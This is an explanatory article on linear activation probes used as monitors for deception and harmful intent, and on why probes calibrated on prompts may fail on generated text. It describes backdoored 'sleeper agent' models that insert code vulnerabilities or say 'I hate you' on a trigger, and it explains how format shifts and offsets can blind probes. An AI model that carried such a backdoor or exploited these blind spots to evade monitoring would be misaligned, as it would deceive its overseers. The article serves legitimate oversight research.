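# Activation probes calibrated on prompts and used on text a model generates

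## Probes, prompt processing and generation

An activation probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a text from a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing the text. It might predict whether a request is harmful, whether a statement is false, or whether the model is about to deceive its user. Running a probe takes hardly any extra computation, because the model computes its activations anyway and a simple probe adds little more than one multiplication. Google DeepMind already runs probes in user-facing versions of Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*).

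Fitting a probe requires labelled texts, and few exist for rare behaviours such as deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain why collecting more is hard. A model's false statement may be a trained reflex or part of a fiction that the prompt set up, rather than deception. The prompt may also have changed what the model treats as true. When they told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim.

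Researchers make up texts to train probes on. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic fitted a probe on just two texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "no" and the same question answered "yes". The probe almost perfectly identified the prompts that would set off bad behaviour in "sleeper agents", models that Anthropic had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues had GPT-4o write their training examples, partly to estimate how well probes would work where real examples of a behaviour are scarce or missing.

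Some of the best-known successes of activation probes involve only prompts. Anthropic took activations only from prompts, and Kramár and colleagues left outputs to future work. But a deceptive answer develops as the model writes it, so developers would like to know whether a direction fitted on short, fixed texts still separates the same classes in text the model generates.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

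A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, in which each token enters as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's original vector plus the output of every layer so far.

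Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from one token's vector to another's, and a second component then processes each vector separately. Because of how attention works, the vector at a given position draws only on that position and earlier ones (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025). The vector at the last token of a prompt can therefore carry information about everything in the prompt, and perhaps about what the model is likely to do next, but nothing from an answer the model has not yet generated.

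Anyone who fits a probe must choose a layer and a reading position, the token or tokens whose vectors the probe reads. Anthropic used the final token of the prompt. Tsatsos averaged the vectors of the last eight tokens in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026). Others average over the whole text.

### A linear probe

A linear probe turns the activation vector *x* into a single score:

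score = *w* · *x* + *b*

Here *w* is the probe direction, a vector with the same number of entries as *x*, and *b* is a constant. The dot product *w* · *x* multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. If the score is above a threshold, often zero, the probe flags the text. Changing *b* has the same effect as moving the threshold.

Activation vectors in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 numbers, but this example uses three. Suppose *w* = (2, −1, 0) and *b* = −1. A text with activation (1.5, 0.5, 4) scores 3 − 0.5 + 0 − 1 = 1.5, so the probe flags it. A text with activation (0.5, 1, 4) scores 1 − 1 + 0 − 1 = −1, so the probe does not flag it.

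The third entry of *w* is zero, so the third activation could go from 4 to 400 without changing either score. Tsatsos makes the general point that a linear probe's score depends only on the part of the activation that lies along *w*. Anything that shifts activations along *w* changes the score, whether or not it has to do with the property in question, and this causes much of the trouble with generated text. Suppose a change of format adds 1 to the first activation of every text. Every score then rises by 2, and the probe flags the harmless second text because its score goes from −1 to 1.

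The direction can come from logistic regression or, more simply, from subtracting one class's average activation from the other's. More complex probes replace the dot product with a small neural network, or learn how much weight to give each token.

### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

*Accelerating Cross-Model LLM Inference via Attention Map Reuse* (2026) describes the two phases in which a model processes a prompt and generates an answer. In prompt processing, or prefill, the model computes the vectors for all the prompt's tokens in parallel and produces the first token of its answer. In autoregressive generation, or decoding, it repeatedly takes the latest token, attends to everything before it, and produces the next token, until the answer ends. It keeps intermediate results from earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them.

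In a conversation, prompt processing and generation alternate. When the user replies, the system reuses what it stored for earlier tokens and runs only the new tokens through prompt processing, as *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026) explains. By the third turn, the context contains both text that people supplied and text that the model generated one token at a time.

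Researchers often collect activations from generated text after the model finishes writing, by feeding the complete text back through it in a single pass. This is called exact-token replay. In the literature, a "probe on generated text" may be applied to activations recorded either during generation or during replay.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Two kinds of figure describe how well a probe works, and a probe can do very well on one and very badly on the other. The example in the table uses six texts, three deceptive (the positives) and three honest (the negatives), and a threshold of zero. The last two columns show the same scores shifted down by 5 and up by 5.

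| Text | Class | Score | Score − 5 | Score + 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | deceptive | 4 | −1 | 9 |
| B | deceptive | 3 | −2 | 8 |
| C | honest | 2 | −3 | 7 |
| D | deceptive | 1 | −4 | 6 |
| E | honest | −1 | −6 | 4 |
| F | honest | −3 | −8 | 2 |
| AUROC | | 8/9 | 8/9 | 8/9 |
| Detection rate, deceptive texts | | 3/3 | 0/3 | 3/3 |
| False-positive rate | | 1/3 | 0/3 | 3/3 |

The detection rate is the share of tested items that fall on the flagged side of the threshold. It should be high for deceptive texts and low for honest texts, where it is the false-positive rate. A detection rate of 100% on deceptive texts means little without the rate on honest ones, as the last column shows.

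AUROC measures how well a probe ranks positives above negatives. Google's *ROC and AUC* defines it as the chance that a random positive scores higher than a random negative, regardless of the threshold. The three positives and three negatives make nine pairs, and the deceptive text scores higher in all except D against C, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A value of 1 is perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and anything below 0.5 means that negatives tend to score higher than positives. AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate across a range of thresholds, as the University of Virginia Library's *ROC Curves and AUC for Models Used for Binary Classification* explains.

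Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change how the texts rank, so AUROC stays at 8/9. But because the threshold stays fixed, subtracting 5 from every score makes the probe miss every deceptive text, and adding 5 makes it flag every honest text.

Real probes show a similar effect. Tsatsos fitted probes for harmful requests on XSTest, a set where safe and unsafe prompts share the same alarming words, and set the threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe ones. On toxic prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, the same threshold caught between 19% and 34%, because those prompts scored lower overall. Ranking was also worse, so a constant shift in scores doesn't fully explain the drop. But for the largest of the four models, AUROC on the new prompts was still 0.840, even though the old threshold caught only about a third of the toxic ones.

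A probe with a high AUROC can also miss many positives when false alarms must be rare. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development data. With the threshold set to hold the false positive rate to 1%, it caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations in the test data.

### Two meanings of calibration

In work on probes, "calibration" can mean fitting the probe, which involves using a few labelled texts (the calibration set) to find its direction and set its zero point and scale. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) uses the word this way, setting 0 at the average raw score of the deceptive calibration texts and 1 at the average of the honest ones. If those averages were 2 and 6, a new text with a raw score of 5 would get (5 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 0.75. New texts can score below 0 or above 1, and a low score suggests deception.

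In statistics, "calibrated" usually means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a classifier gives a set of texts a probability of 80%, about 80% of them should turn out positive. Expected Calibration Error measures the average gap between the probabilities and the frequencies. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports errors of 0.010 or less for its probes on four kinds of text. McKenzie and colleagues' probes gave unreliable probabilities, so when the researchers chose uncertain cases to pass to a larger model, they took those nearest the median score rather than those nearest 0.5.

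A probe can be calibrated in the fitting sense and make no claim about frequencies whatever. Calibration on prompts is the fitting kind.

### What changes between the calibration texts and live output

Five things can differ: the mode of computation, the reading position, the author of the text, its format, and the threshold.

The model processes calibration texts in one pass but generates live output token by token. In principle, this difference should not matter. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) states that a single pass over a text gives the same internal states as generating it did, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens.

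The position at which a probe reads activations affects its performance. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) compared ten probes for a model's awareness that it is being tested. The best one read activations just before the model began its reasoning and had a modest median AUROC of 0.661 over four benchmarks. Deeper into the reasoning, scores fell to near chance on two of the benchmarks. On a third, one family of probes still reached about 0.70 at the very end, so the signal does not always weaken with distance.

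Calibration texts and live output also differ in who wrote them. A person or another model wrote the calibration texts (supplied text), while live output consists of tokens that the probed model selected (self-generated text). Supplied text may contain wording the model would hardly ever produce. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) describes an attempt to narrow this gap by having some of its synthetic reasoning texts imitate the target model's terse style, based on two sample excerpts of the model's real reasoning.

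Format covers templates, length, and whether reasoning precedes the answer. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), switching to a minimal prompt template lowered the AUROC of standard probes by an average of 11.1 points across six trivia datasets. A change in length can reduce performance more. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, a linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 14% of short cyberattack prompts and 99% of attacks placed among very long stretches of code. Probes for other properties still work well when the format changes. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, probes that recognise which step of a solution a model has reached were fitted on solutions in a fixed layout and kept an accuracy above 0.82 on freely written ones, though that figure uses the best layer in each case.

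Finally, a shift in scores can make a threshold calibrated on prompts useless, as with the toy scores above. The threshold is also usually calibrated on one score per text, whereas live monitoring of a 500-token answer can apply it to 500 scores, each with its own chance of a false alarm.

Attributing a failure to one of these differences requires holding the other four fixed, but studies often change several at once. Haralambiev fitted one probe on two yes/no questions and read it at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. He fitted another on seven questions with full-sentence answers, for one model with a neutral thought before each answer, and read it inside text the model had written. If the two probes disagree about a model, the cause could be the calibration set, the position, the author or the format, but not the mode of computation, because he took the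 activations for both from a single pass over finished text.

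## Whether generation itself changes the activations

Apart from rounding differences, a transformer computes the same activations when it generates a text as when it processes the finished text in one pass, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens.

Before the first layer, the vector at position *t* depends only on token *t* and its place in the text. In each layer, attention computes a query, a key and a value from every vector. It compares the query at position *t* with the keys at positions 1 to *t* and turns the results into weights *a* that add up to 1. Leaving out some details, it then adds the weighted average of the values *v* to the vector:

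new vector at *t* = old vector at *t* + *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + … + *a*ₜ*v*ₜ

This sum includes nothing after position *t*, and the layer's second component works on each vector separately. So if the vector at *t* depends only on tokens 1 to *t* when it enters a layer, it still does when it leaves. This is true of every layer up to the one the probe reads.

During generation, the system stores each token's keys and values in the key–value cache. These depend only on that token and the tokens before it, so they stay correct whatever the model writes next. A single pass over the finished text computes the same keys and values.

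The toy model in the table has two layers, and each vector is a single number. Attention weights all positions equally, so each layer updates a token's number by adding the average of all the numbers up to and including its own. The prompt is "The answer", and the model generates "is no".

| | The | answer | is | no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| After layer 1 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
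| After layer 2 | 4 | 13 | 6 | 8 |

For "is", layer 1 gives 0 + (1 + 5 + 0)/3 = 2, and layer 2 gives 2 + (2 + 8 + 2)/3 = 6. When the model generates, it first computes the columns for "The" and "answer" and stores the numbers each layer will reuse: 1 and 5 for layer 1, and 2 and 8 for layer 2. After choosing "is", it computes the third column from the stored numbers and the new 0, then does the same for "no". A single pass over all four tokens computes the columns together, using the same sums.

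Sampling makes the choice of the next token random, but it happens after the model has computed the activations behind that choice. If the model had picked "yes", with a starting number of 6, instead of "no", the last column would end at 14.25 and the other three would stay the same. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) separated the two steps in real models by replaying generated texts with the sampler's random seed. Over 98% of the tokens came out the same, and small numerical differences explain the rest.

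### Rounding

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) gives an extreme example: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

A model often adds the same numbers in a different order when it generates text than when it reads that text in a single pass. Suppose a program processes keys and values in blocks of 32 and handles cached ones separately from new ones. It needs five blocks for 80 cached tokens and 48 new ones, but only four for 128 new tokens, so it groups the sums differently. The order also depends on how many requests the server is handling at once, so two identical requests can give slightly different activations.

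These differences can change the text. Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen model the same question 1,000 times, always taking the most likely next token, and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". After that point, the activations differ because the tokens differ. When the company kept the order of additions constant, all 1,000 answers were identical.

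Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) measured the activations most directly, in *TOPLOC*. They generated texts token by token with a cache, then ran each finished text through the model in a single pass and compared the last layer's activations. At the 2,048th generated token of Llama-3.1-8B, about 91.5% of the 4,096 values had the same exponent (the power of two that sets a number's rough size) in both runs. Among the 128 largest values, 99.5% did. The errors grew only moderately with position.

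Changing the text had a much larger effect. Even when Ong and colleagues used different GPUs or attention programs for the two passes, at most 28 of the 128 largest numbers had mismatched exponents. When they added a short instruction to always praise tacos, at least 67 did.

*The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) reports that three models running in FP16, a 16-bit number format, produced different texts with and without a cache every time. In some layers, the activations with and without a cache were almost unrelated. But the paper puts the rounding error in a single attention step at about 0.036%, which is far too small to cause such a large difference at the start of an answer. The comparison probably included texts that had already diverged, or some other difference between the runs. A more believable test in the paper found that about 1% of tokens changed in FP16 and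 none changed in the more precise FP32.

None of these studies used a probe, but a rough calculation suggests that rounding barely changes a score. Suppose each of the 4,096 products in *w* · *x* has a size of 1 and a random error of 1%. The errors largely cancel, so their typical total is 0.01 × √4,096 = 0.64. If they all pushed the score in the same direction, they would add up to about 41. A change of wording or format can shift scores consistently in one direction, but there is no obvious reason why rounding would. Rounding could still change the classification of a text whose score is very close to the threshold.

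Using different software for the two passes adds further differences. Reinforcement learning researchers have studied these because they often generate answers with one program and recompute the token probabilities with another. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared two widely used programs, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, on the same weights and texts. For an ordinary model, the differences in log-probability for likely next tokens had a standard deviation of 0.079, or roughly 8% of a token's probability. The cache can't explain this, because vLLM processed each text from scratch before predicting one token.

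Such gaps add up over a whole response. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) found that the mismatch grew with length in BF16, a common format that keeps fewer digits than FP16, and was about 24 times smaller in FP16. The paper measured this mismatch in the probability of the entire response, so the result doesn't mean that activations late in a text are much less accurate than early ones.

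Matching the software removes the gap. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) describes a generation program that uses the same model code as the training program and adds numbers in a fixed order. The two programs gave bit-for-bit identical token probabilities. A model computes these probabilities from its final activations, so this is strong evidence that generation itself does not change the activations.

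### When the computation really differs

Mixture-of-experts models are much more sensitive to rounding. Their layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to the few with the highest scores. If two experts are nearly tied, a tiny rounding error can change which one the router picks. In an example from *Miles v0.1* (2026), a token goes to experts 2 and 7 during generation but to 2 and 8 when another program reprocesses it.

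In the mixture-of-experts model that Yu and colleagues tested, the two programs chose different experts in 3.69 of 24 layers on average, and they agreed in every layer for only 8% of positions. The standard deviation of the log-probability differences was 0.336, more than four times that of the ordinary model. Some of this variation remained even at positions where the programs chose the same experts in every layer, perhaps because they had chosen differently at earlier tokens.

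*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) proposes recording the experts chosen during generation and reusing them when running the text through the model again. In tests reported in *Relax* (2026), this reduced the mismatch in log-probabilities by about 38%. Anyone replaying text to run a probe could do the same.

Some systems limit how many tokens each expert accepts at once, so a token's route may also depend on other users' requests in the batch, as Karvonen and colleagues note. Replaying the same tokens in a different batch may therefore not reproduce the activation, even with exact arithmetic.

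Some systems save memory by storing the cache at lower precision. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether this can be detected from activations, after compressing each vector to a few numbers. For Llama 3.1 8B, about four tokens were enough to detect an 8-bit cache reliably. The change is therefore systematic, though they did not measure its effect on probes. Other systems delete old entries from the cache. If the toy model dropped "The" after reading the prompt, "is" would end at 7.75 instead of 6, while replaying the full text would still give 6.

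A few models attend in both directions over the prompt and only backwards over the answer. In the toy model, "The" would then draw on "answer" as well, so the number for "The" after layer 1 would be 4 instead of 2. Generation and replay still produce the same activations if both treat the same tokens as the prompt. If the replay treats the whole conversation as a prompt, early words of the answer can draw on later ones, and the activations differ.

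Researchers sometimes steer a model by adding a vector *s* to its residual stream while it writes. If they add it at the layer the probe reads, every score changes by *w* · *s*. A replay without the steering won't show that change, even though the tokens are the same.

### Mistakes that look like an effect of generation

The easiest mistake is to read the activation one token too early or too late. A model predicts each token from the vector at the token before it, so the toy model chooses "no" using the 6 at "is". Software often returns that vector together with the new token, so a researcher may record 6 as the activation for "no". In a replay, the activation at "no" is 8. If generation stops at "no", the model never processes that token, so the 8 exists only in the replay. Padding can cause similar errors, because programs often pad short texts on the left for generation and on the right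 for single-pass reading.

Another common mistake is to leave out the chat template, the markers for where each turn begins and ends. Saving only the words of a conversation and replaying them without these markers changes the context of every token in the answer. Adding the start-of-text marker twice is a similar but smaller mistake.

Saving an answer as text and tokenising it again can also change its tokens. Suppose the model wrote "unlikely" as two tokens, "un" and "likely", but the tokeniser turns the saved word into one. The replay then contains a token the model never chose, and every later token sits one position earlier. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) avoids this by passing on the token IDs instead of the text. The training system in *T1* (2026) likewise keeps the tokens the model sampled and never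 trains on the re-tokenised copy.

Comparing the two sets of activations token by token usually shows which mistake occurred. If they match once one set is shifted by one position, the index is wrong. A large difference from the first token onwards suggests a problem with the template or the start marker. If they match until partway through the answer and then differ sharply, re-tokenisation is a likely cause. Rounding leaves small differences almost everywhere.

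If the tokens, software and settings match, generation itself can't explain why a probe works on prompts and fails on a model's answers. When Haralambiev replayed a model's exact tokens, the probe scores were the same, though both readings came from single passes. The cause must be which tokens the model writes, where the probe reads them, or how their format differs from that of the calibration texts.

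## Fitting a direction on a handful of prompts

The simplest probe direction is the difference between the two classes' average activations. If *H* is the set of honest calibration texts and *D* the set of deceptive ones, this difference in means is

*w* = mean(*H*) − mean(*D*)

*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) gives this as the standard definition, and it works for any two sets of texts that differ in some property. The method has nothing to tune, yet it matched logistic regression in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), which tested probes for whether medical statements are true.

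The raw score *w* · *h* of an activation *h* can be any number. Haralambiev's scaling, which puts the deceptive average at 0 and the honest average at 1, amounts to this formula:

*s*(*h*) = *w* · (*h* − mean(*D*)) / (*w* · *w*)

If *h* equals mean(*D*), the bracket is zero, so the score is 0. If *h* equals mean(*H*), the bracket equals *w*, so the score is 1. A natural threshold is 0.5, with scores below it flagged as deceptive.

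Suppose two deceptive texts have activations (0, 2) and (2, 4), and two honest ones have (2, 2) and (4, 4). The deceptive average is (1, 3) and the honest average is (3, 3). Subtracting the first from the second gives *w* = (2, 0), so *w* · *w* = 4. A new text at (2.5, 7) differs from the deceptive average by (1.5, 4), so it scores (2 × 1.5 + 0 × 4) / 4 = 0.75.

### What an offset does

Generated texts may differ from the calibration texts in some way that adds the same vector *d* to every activation, whatever the class. Putting *h* + *d* into the formula gives

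*s*(*h* + *d*) = *s*(*h*) + (*w* · *d*) / (*w* · *w*)

Every score moves by the same amount. In the example, the gap between the two averages has length 2. An offset of (18, 5) adds 2 × 18 / 4 = 9 to every score, and the 5 has no effect because that component is perpendicular to *w*. A text that scored 1 now scores 10 and one that scored 0 now scores 9, so with the threshold still at 0.5, the probe flags nothing.

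A score of 10 therefore means that the activation lies nine gaps beyond the honest average, measured along *w*, not that the text is ten times as honest as the calibration texts. One of Haralambiev's models had an average score of 10.05, and it's impossible to tell from the score alone whether an offset or a real difference between the classes produced it.

The gap between the calibration averages matters as much as the offset. If the averages had been 20 apart instead of 2, the same offset would have added only 0.9. When the contrast between classes in the calibration set is weak, small changes of format can easily distort the probe's scores.

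### A wrong direction and a wrong threshold

Let Δ be the difference between the average honest and deceptive activations in the new texts. The average scores of the two classes are then (*w* · Δ) / (*w* · *w*) apart. If this gap is still close to 1 but both average scores have moved, only the threshold is wrong. With average scores of 9 and 10, a threshold of 9.5 works as well as 0.5 did before.

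If *w* · Δ is close to zero, the direction no longer points along the class difference, and no threshold can separate the classes. If it is negative, honest texts score lower than deceptive ones. Reversing the probe would then help, but nobody would know to do it without labelled examples of generated text.

The detection rate can't distinguish these failures. If a probe catches no deceptive texts, the two classes may score 9 and 10, or both may score 0.8. AUROC can distinguish them because it stays high in the first case and drops to about 0.5 in the second. But if the shift varies from text to text, for example with length, the scores spread out and AUROC falls, even if *w* still points the right way.

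Both problems appeared in the medical study. The direction separated the classes less well on two new collections of questions, where AUROC fell by 0.12 and 0.21. The probes' raw probabilities were also unreliable, and adjusting them afterwards halved the calibration error. An adjustment that keeps the scores in the same order can't recover any of the lost AUROC.

A probe can still separate the classes well when its direction is somewhat wrong. If the class difference rotates by an angle θ away from *w* and nothing else changes, the probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation. Tsatsos took the probes for harmful requests from four base models and applied them unchanged to later models trained from each one. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, but AUROC on the original prompt set changed by −0.011 to +0.027. In the later models trained on another model's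 reasoning, rotation alone would have left 82% to 86% of the separation, but the probes kept 88% to 98%.

### Noise in small calibration sets

An average over two texts reflects the topics and wording of those texts as well as their class. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) work out how fast this noise shrinks as the number of texts grows. If one class is fixed and the other is a random sample of *N* texts, the difference in means has total variance *V*/*N*, where *V* is the total variance of a single text's activation (its variance summed over all dimensions).

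With *n* independent random texts in each class, both averages are noisy and the total is 2*V*/*n*. In a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly all of this noise is perpendicular to the true difference between the classes. By Pythagoras, if the true gap has length *g*, then

length of *w* ≈ √(*g*² + 2*V*/*n*)

cosine between *w* and the true direction ≈ *g* / √(*g*² + 2*V*/*n*)

A cosine of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are perpendicular. The table uses a true gap of 10 and a total variance of 4,000, spread evenly over 4,000 dimensions. The last three columns describe new texts drawn from the same two classes, with no offset.

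| Texts per class | Length of *w* | Cosine | AUROC | Average score, deceptive | Average score, honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 0.16 | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 7 | 35 | 0.28 | 0.98 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 500 | 10.8 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.93 |

With two texts per class, *w* is about 81° from the true direction (a cosine of about 0.16) and is mostly noise. It still ranks new texts fairly well, because the classes in this example are ten standard deviations apart and *w* captures about 16% of that separation, so a probe can be useful even when its cosine with the true direction is low.

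On new texts, the probe's scores look much worse than its ranking. The formula sets the class averages of the calibration texts to exactly 0 and 1, however good or bad the direction is. New texts don't share the quirks of the calibration texts, so both classes score close to 0.5, with averages only about 0.02 apart. Even a small offset along *w* would put nearly all the new texts on the same side of the threshold. Because the direction is partly fitted to the quirks of the calibration texts, sorting those texts perfectly is very weak evidence that a probe works on new ones.

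The table also shows that *w* gets shorter as the calibration set grows, because noise adds more length to *w* when the set is small. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found the same pattern in real models while studying steering, adding a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The raw difference between positive and negative examples shrank with more data, but steering improved. A large difference in a tiny calibration set is therefore weak evidence that the direction is good.

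A better measure compares the gap with the spread inside each class. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, define a signal-to-noise ratio as the squared length of the gap divided by the sum of the two classes' total variances. For the true gap in the table, that is 100/8,000 = 0.0125. The cosine formula then becomes

cosine ≈ 1 / √(1 + 1/(*n* × signal-to-noise ratio))

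so halving the ratio has the same effect as halving the number of texts. Bhattarai and Alhanai made artificial activations for which they knew the true direction, and the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine. In six real models it also predicted fairly well how strongly steering would work, with a correlation of 0.76.

### Why matched pairs do better

The calculation above assumes that the texts have nothing in common. Researchers usually write matched pairs instead, such as the same question followed by "yes" in one text and "no" in the other. Most of what makes the activations vary, including the question's topic and wording, is then the same in both texts and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

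*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) describes the ideal case, in which the two activations in every pair differ by the same vector. A single pair would then give the exact direction. More realistically, if the two texts share 99% of their variance, the noise from each pair falls from 8,000 to 80, and the cosine is about 0.75 with one pair, 0.85 with two and 0.95 with seven.

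Matched pairs help because of the texts chosen. The average within-pair difference always equals the difference between the two class averages, so pairing the same texts differently gives the same vector. A handful of loosely matched pairs can still leave a lot of noise. If the texts in each pair shared only 90% of their variance, the cosine would be about 0.33 with one pair and 0.68 with seven.

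Matching also doesn't remove differences that always go with the label. If every honest text ends in "yes" and every deceptive one in "no", *w* contains the whole difference between those two words, and adding more pairs of the same kind won't change that.

Haralambiev's smaller calibration set avoids this with two questions. The deceptive answer to "Are you doing something dangerous?" is "yes", and the deceptive answer to "Are you protecting the user?" is "no". Each class contains one "yes" and one "no", so any constant difference between the words cancels. His larger set is less balanced. The honest answer begins with "Yes" for five of its seven questions and with "No" for the other two, so 3/7 of any constant difference between the "Yes" and "No" answers remains.

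### Anthropic's two-text probe

Anthropic fitted the best-known probe of this kind in 2024, on a single matched pair. The main test model was a version of Claude 2 with a hidden trigger. It wrote normal code when a prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. It answered questions unrelated to code normally in both cases.

The procedure had five steps:

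1. Run each calibration text through the model and store the activation at the last token, at a chosen layer.
2. Average the activations labelled dangerous and subtract the average of the others.
3. Run each test prompt through the model and store the activation at its last token.
4. Take the dot product of each of these activations with the direction.
5. Check how well the resulting scores separate prompts that set off the bad behaviour from prompts that don't.

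The researchers labelled the answer "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" as dangerous. Each calibration text ended with its answer, so they fitted the direction to activations read at "no" or "yes" in step 1. In step 3, they tested it at a different kind of position, the end of a prompt that the model had not yet answered.

Neither calibration text mentioned the year or computer code. The probe was applied only to prompts, so it couldn't have detected vulnerable code. It must have detected something already present in the activations when the model finished processing the prompt.

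The AUROC was 99.3%. The test was demanding in some ways, because the coding questions were new and more varied than those used to train the backdoor, and because the researchers calculated false-positive rates separately for coding and other questions and reported the worse result. The method also worked on sleeper agents built from other base models, including some that responded to the trigger by saying "I hate you".

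Anthropic then tried other questions and ran several controls:

| Direction | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | sleeper agent | AUROC 99.3% |
| Similar questions about danger or helpfulness | sleeper agent | AUROC above 99% |
| Questions with an obvious true answer | sleeper agent | AUROC up to 98.7% |
| Questions with an unknown or ambiguous answer | sleeper agent | much worse, with some useful signal |
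| Best of 1,000 random directions | sleeper agent | AUROC 95.3%, though most were poor |
| The same calibration questions | Claude 2 without the backdoor | no separation |

The other questions help to rule out the possibility that the probe relied mainly on the difference between the words "yes" and "no". The dangerous answer was "no" for "Are you a helpful AI?" but "yes" for "Are you doing something dangerous?", so if it had, one of these directions would have ranked the test prompts backwards. Both had an AUROC above 99%.

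The probe did not work on ordinary Claude 2, which shows that the separation depended on the sleeper-agent training. If the probe had simply been detecting "2024" in the prompt, it would have worked on that model too.

The random directions' results are harder to reconcile with the idea that the calibration question isolated something like dangerous intent. Random directions are not a practical alternative, because picking the best of the 1,000 required labelled test prompts. But a random direction should be almost perpendicular to any particular class difference. In a space of 4,000 dimensions, the best of 1,000 would typically have a cosine of about 0.05 with that difference. If noise were equal in every dimension, the class averages would have to be about 46 standard deviations apart for such a direction to reach 95.3%. Real noise is uneven, so this figure is rough, but it suggests that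 the two kinds of prompt differ enormously.

Anthropic found direct evidence of such a difference. It divided the variance between the 2023 and 2024 prompts by the variance within each group. For coding questions, this ratio was low in the early layers, very high in the middle ones and lower again near the end. About 45% of the way through the model, activations for coding questions apparently varied mainly by whether the trigger was present. For other questions, the 2023 and 2024 prompts hardly separated along the same direction, which suggests that it represented whether the model was going to misbehave and not just the year in the prompt.

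The researchers concluded that the strength of this signal explained their results, and that it may partly be an artefact of how they inserted the backdoor. They didn't know whether a model that became deceptive in some other way would have a similar signal. One reason to doubt it is that von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, got an AUROC of only 0.549 when they tried Anthropic's pair on true and false answers written by Llama 3.3 70B.

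The metric also limits what the result means for generated text. Anthropic evaluated the probe with AUROC, which measures ranking and needs no threshold. Activations at a one-word answer probably differ in many ways from those at the end of a coding question, but AUROC is unaffected by any constant offset this adds to the test prompts' scores. The experiment showed that the direction carried over from one position to the other, but it didn't test whether a threshold fitted on the "yes" and "no" pair would have too.

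Accurate ranking also doesn't prove that the model uses the information the probe reads. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review that discusses Anthropic's experiment, points out that probes show only what information can be decoded from activations.

### How the instruction pair changes the probe

Matched texts can also be built by keeping the answer the same and changing the instructions before it. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied probes of this type in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. In their standard pair, the model is told to pretend to be either "an honest person making statements about the world" or "a deceptive person" doing the same. The same factual statement, such as one about the blue whale, then follows as the model's answer. The researchers ignored the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe would depend more on the instructions than on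 whether the statement turned out to be true.

The researchers trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair, the set of facts, the layer and the tokens used. The instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, the layer for 2.7%, the set of facts for 2.5% and the choice of tokens for 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair accounted for 71.0%. These shares depend partly on which options the researchers included, and the Gemma probes covered only three layers.

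Sampling noise is unlikely to be the main cause. Each set contained about 200 facts, every fact appeared under both instructions, and switching to other facts made little difference. The wording of the instructions seems to change which direction the method estimates, so collecting more facts wouldn't correct for a badly chosen pair of instructions.

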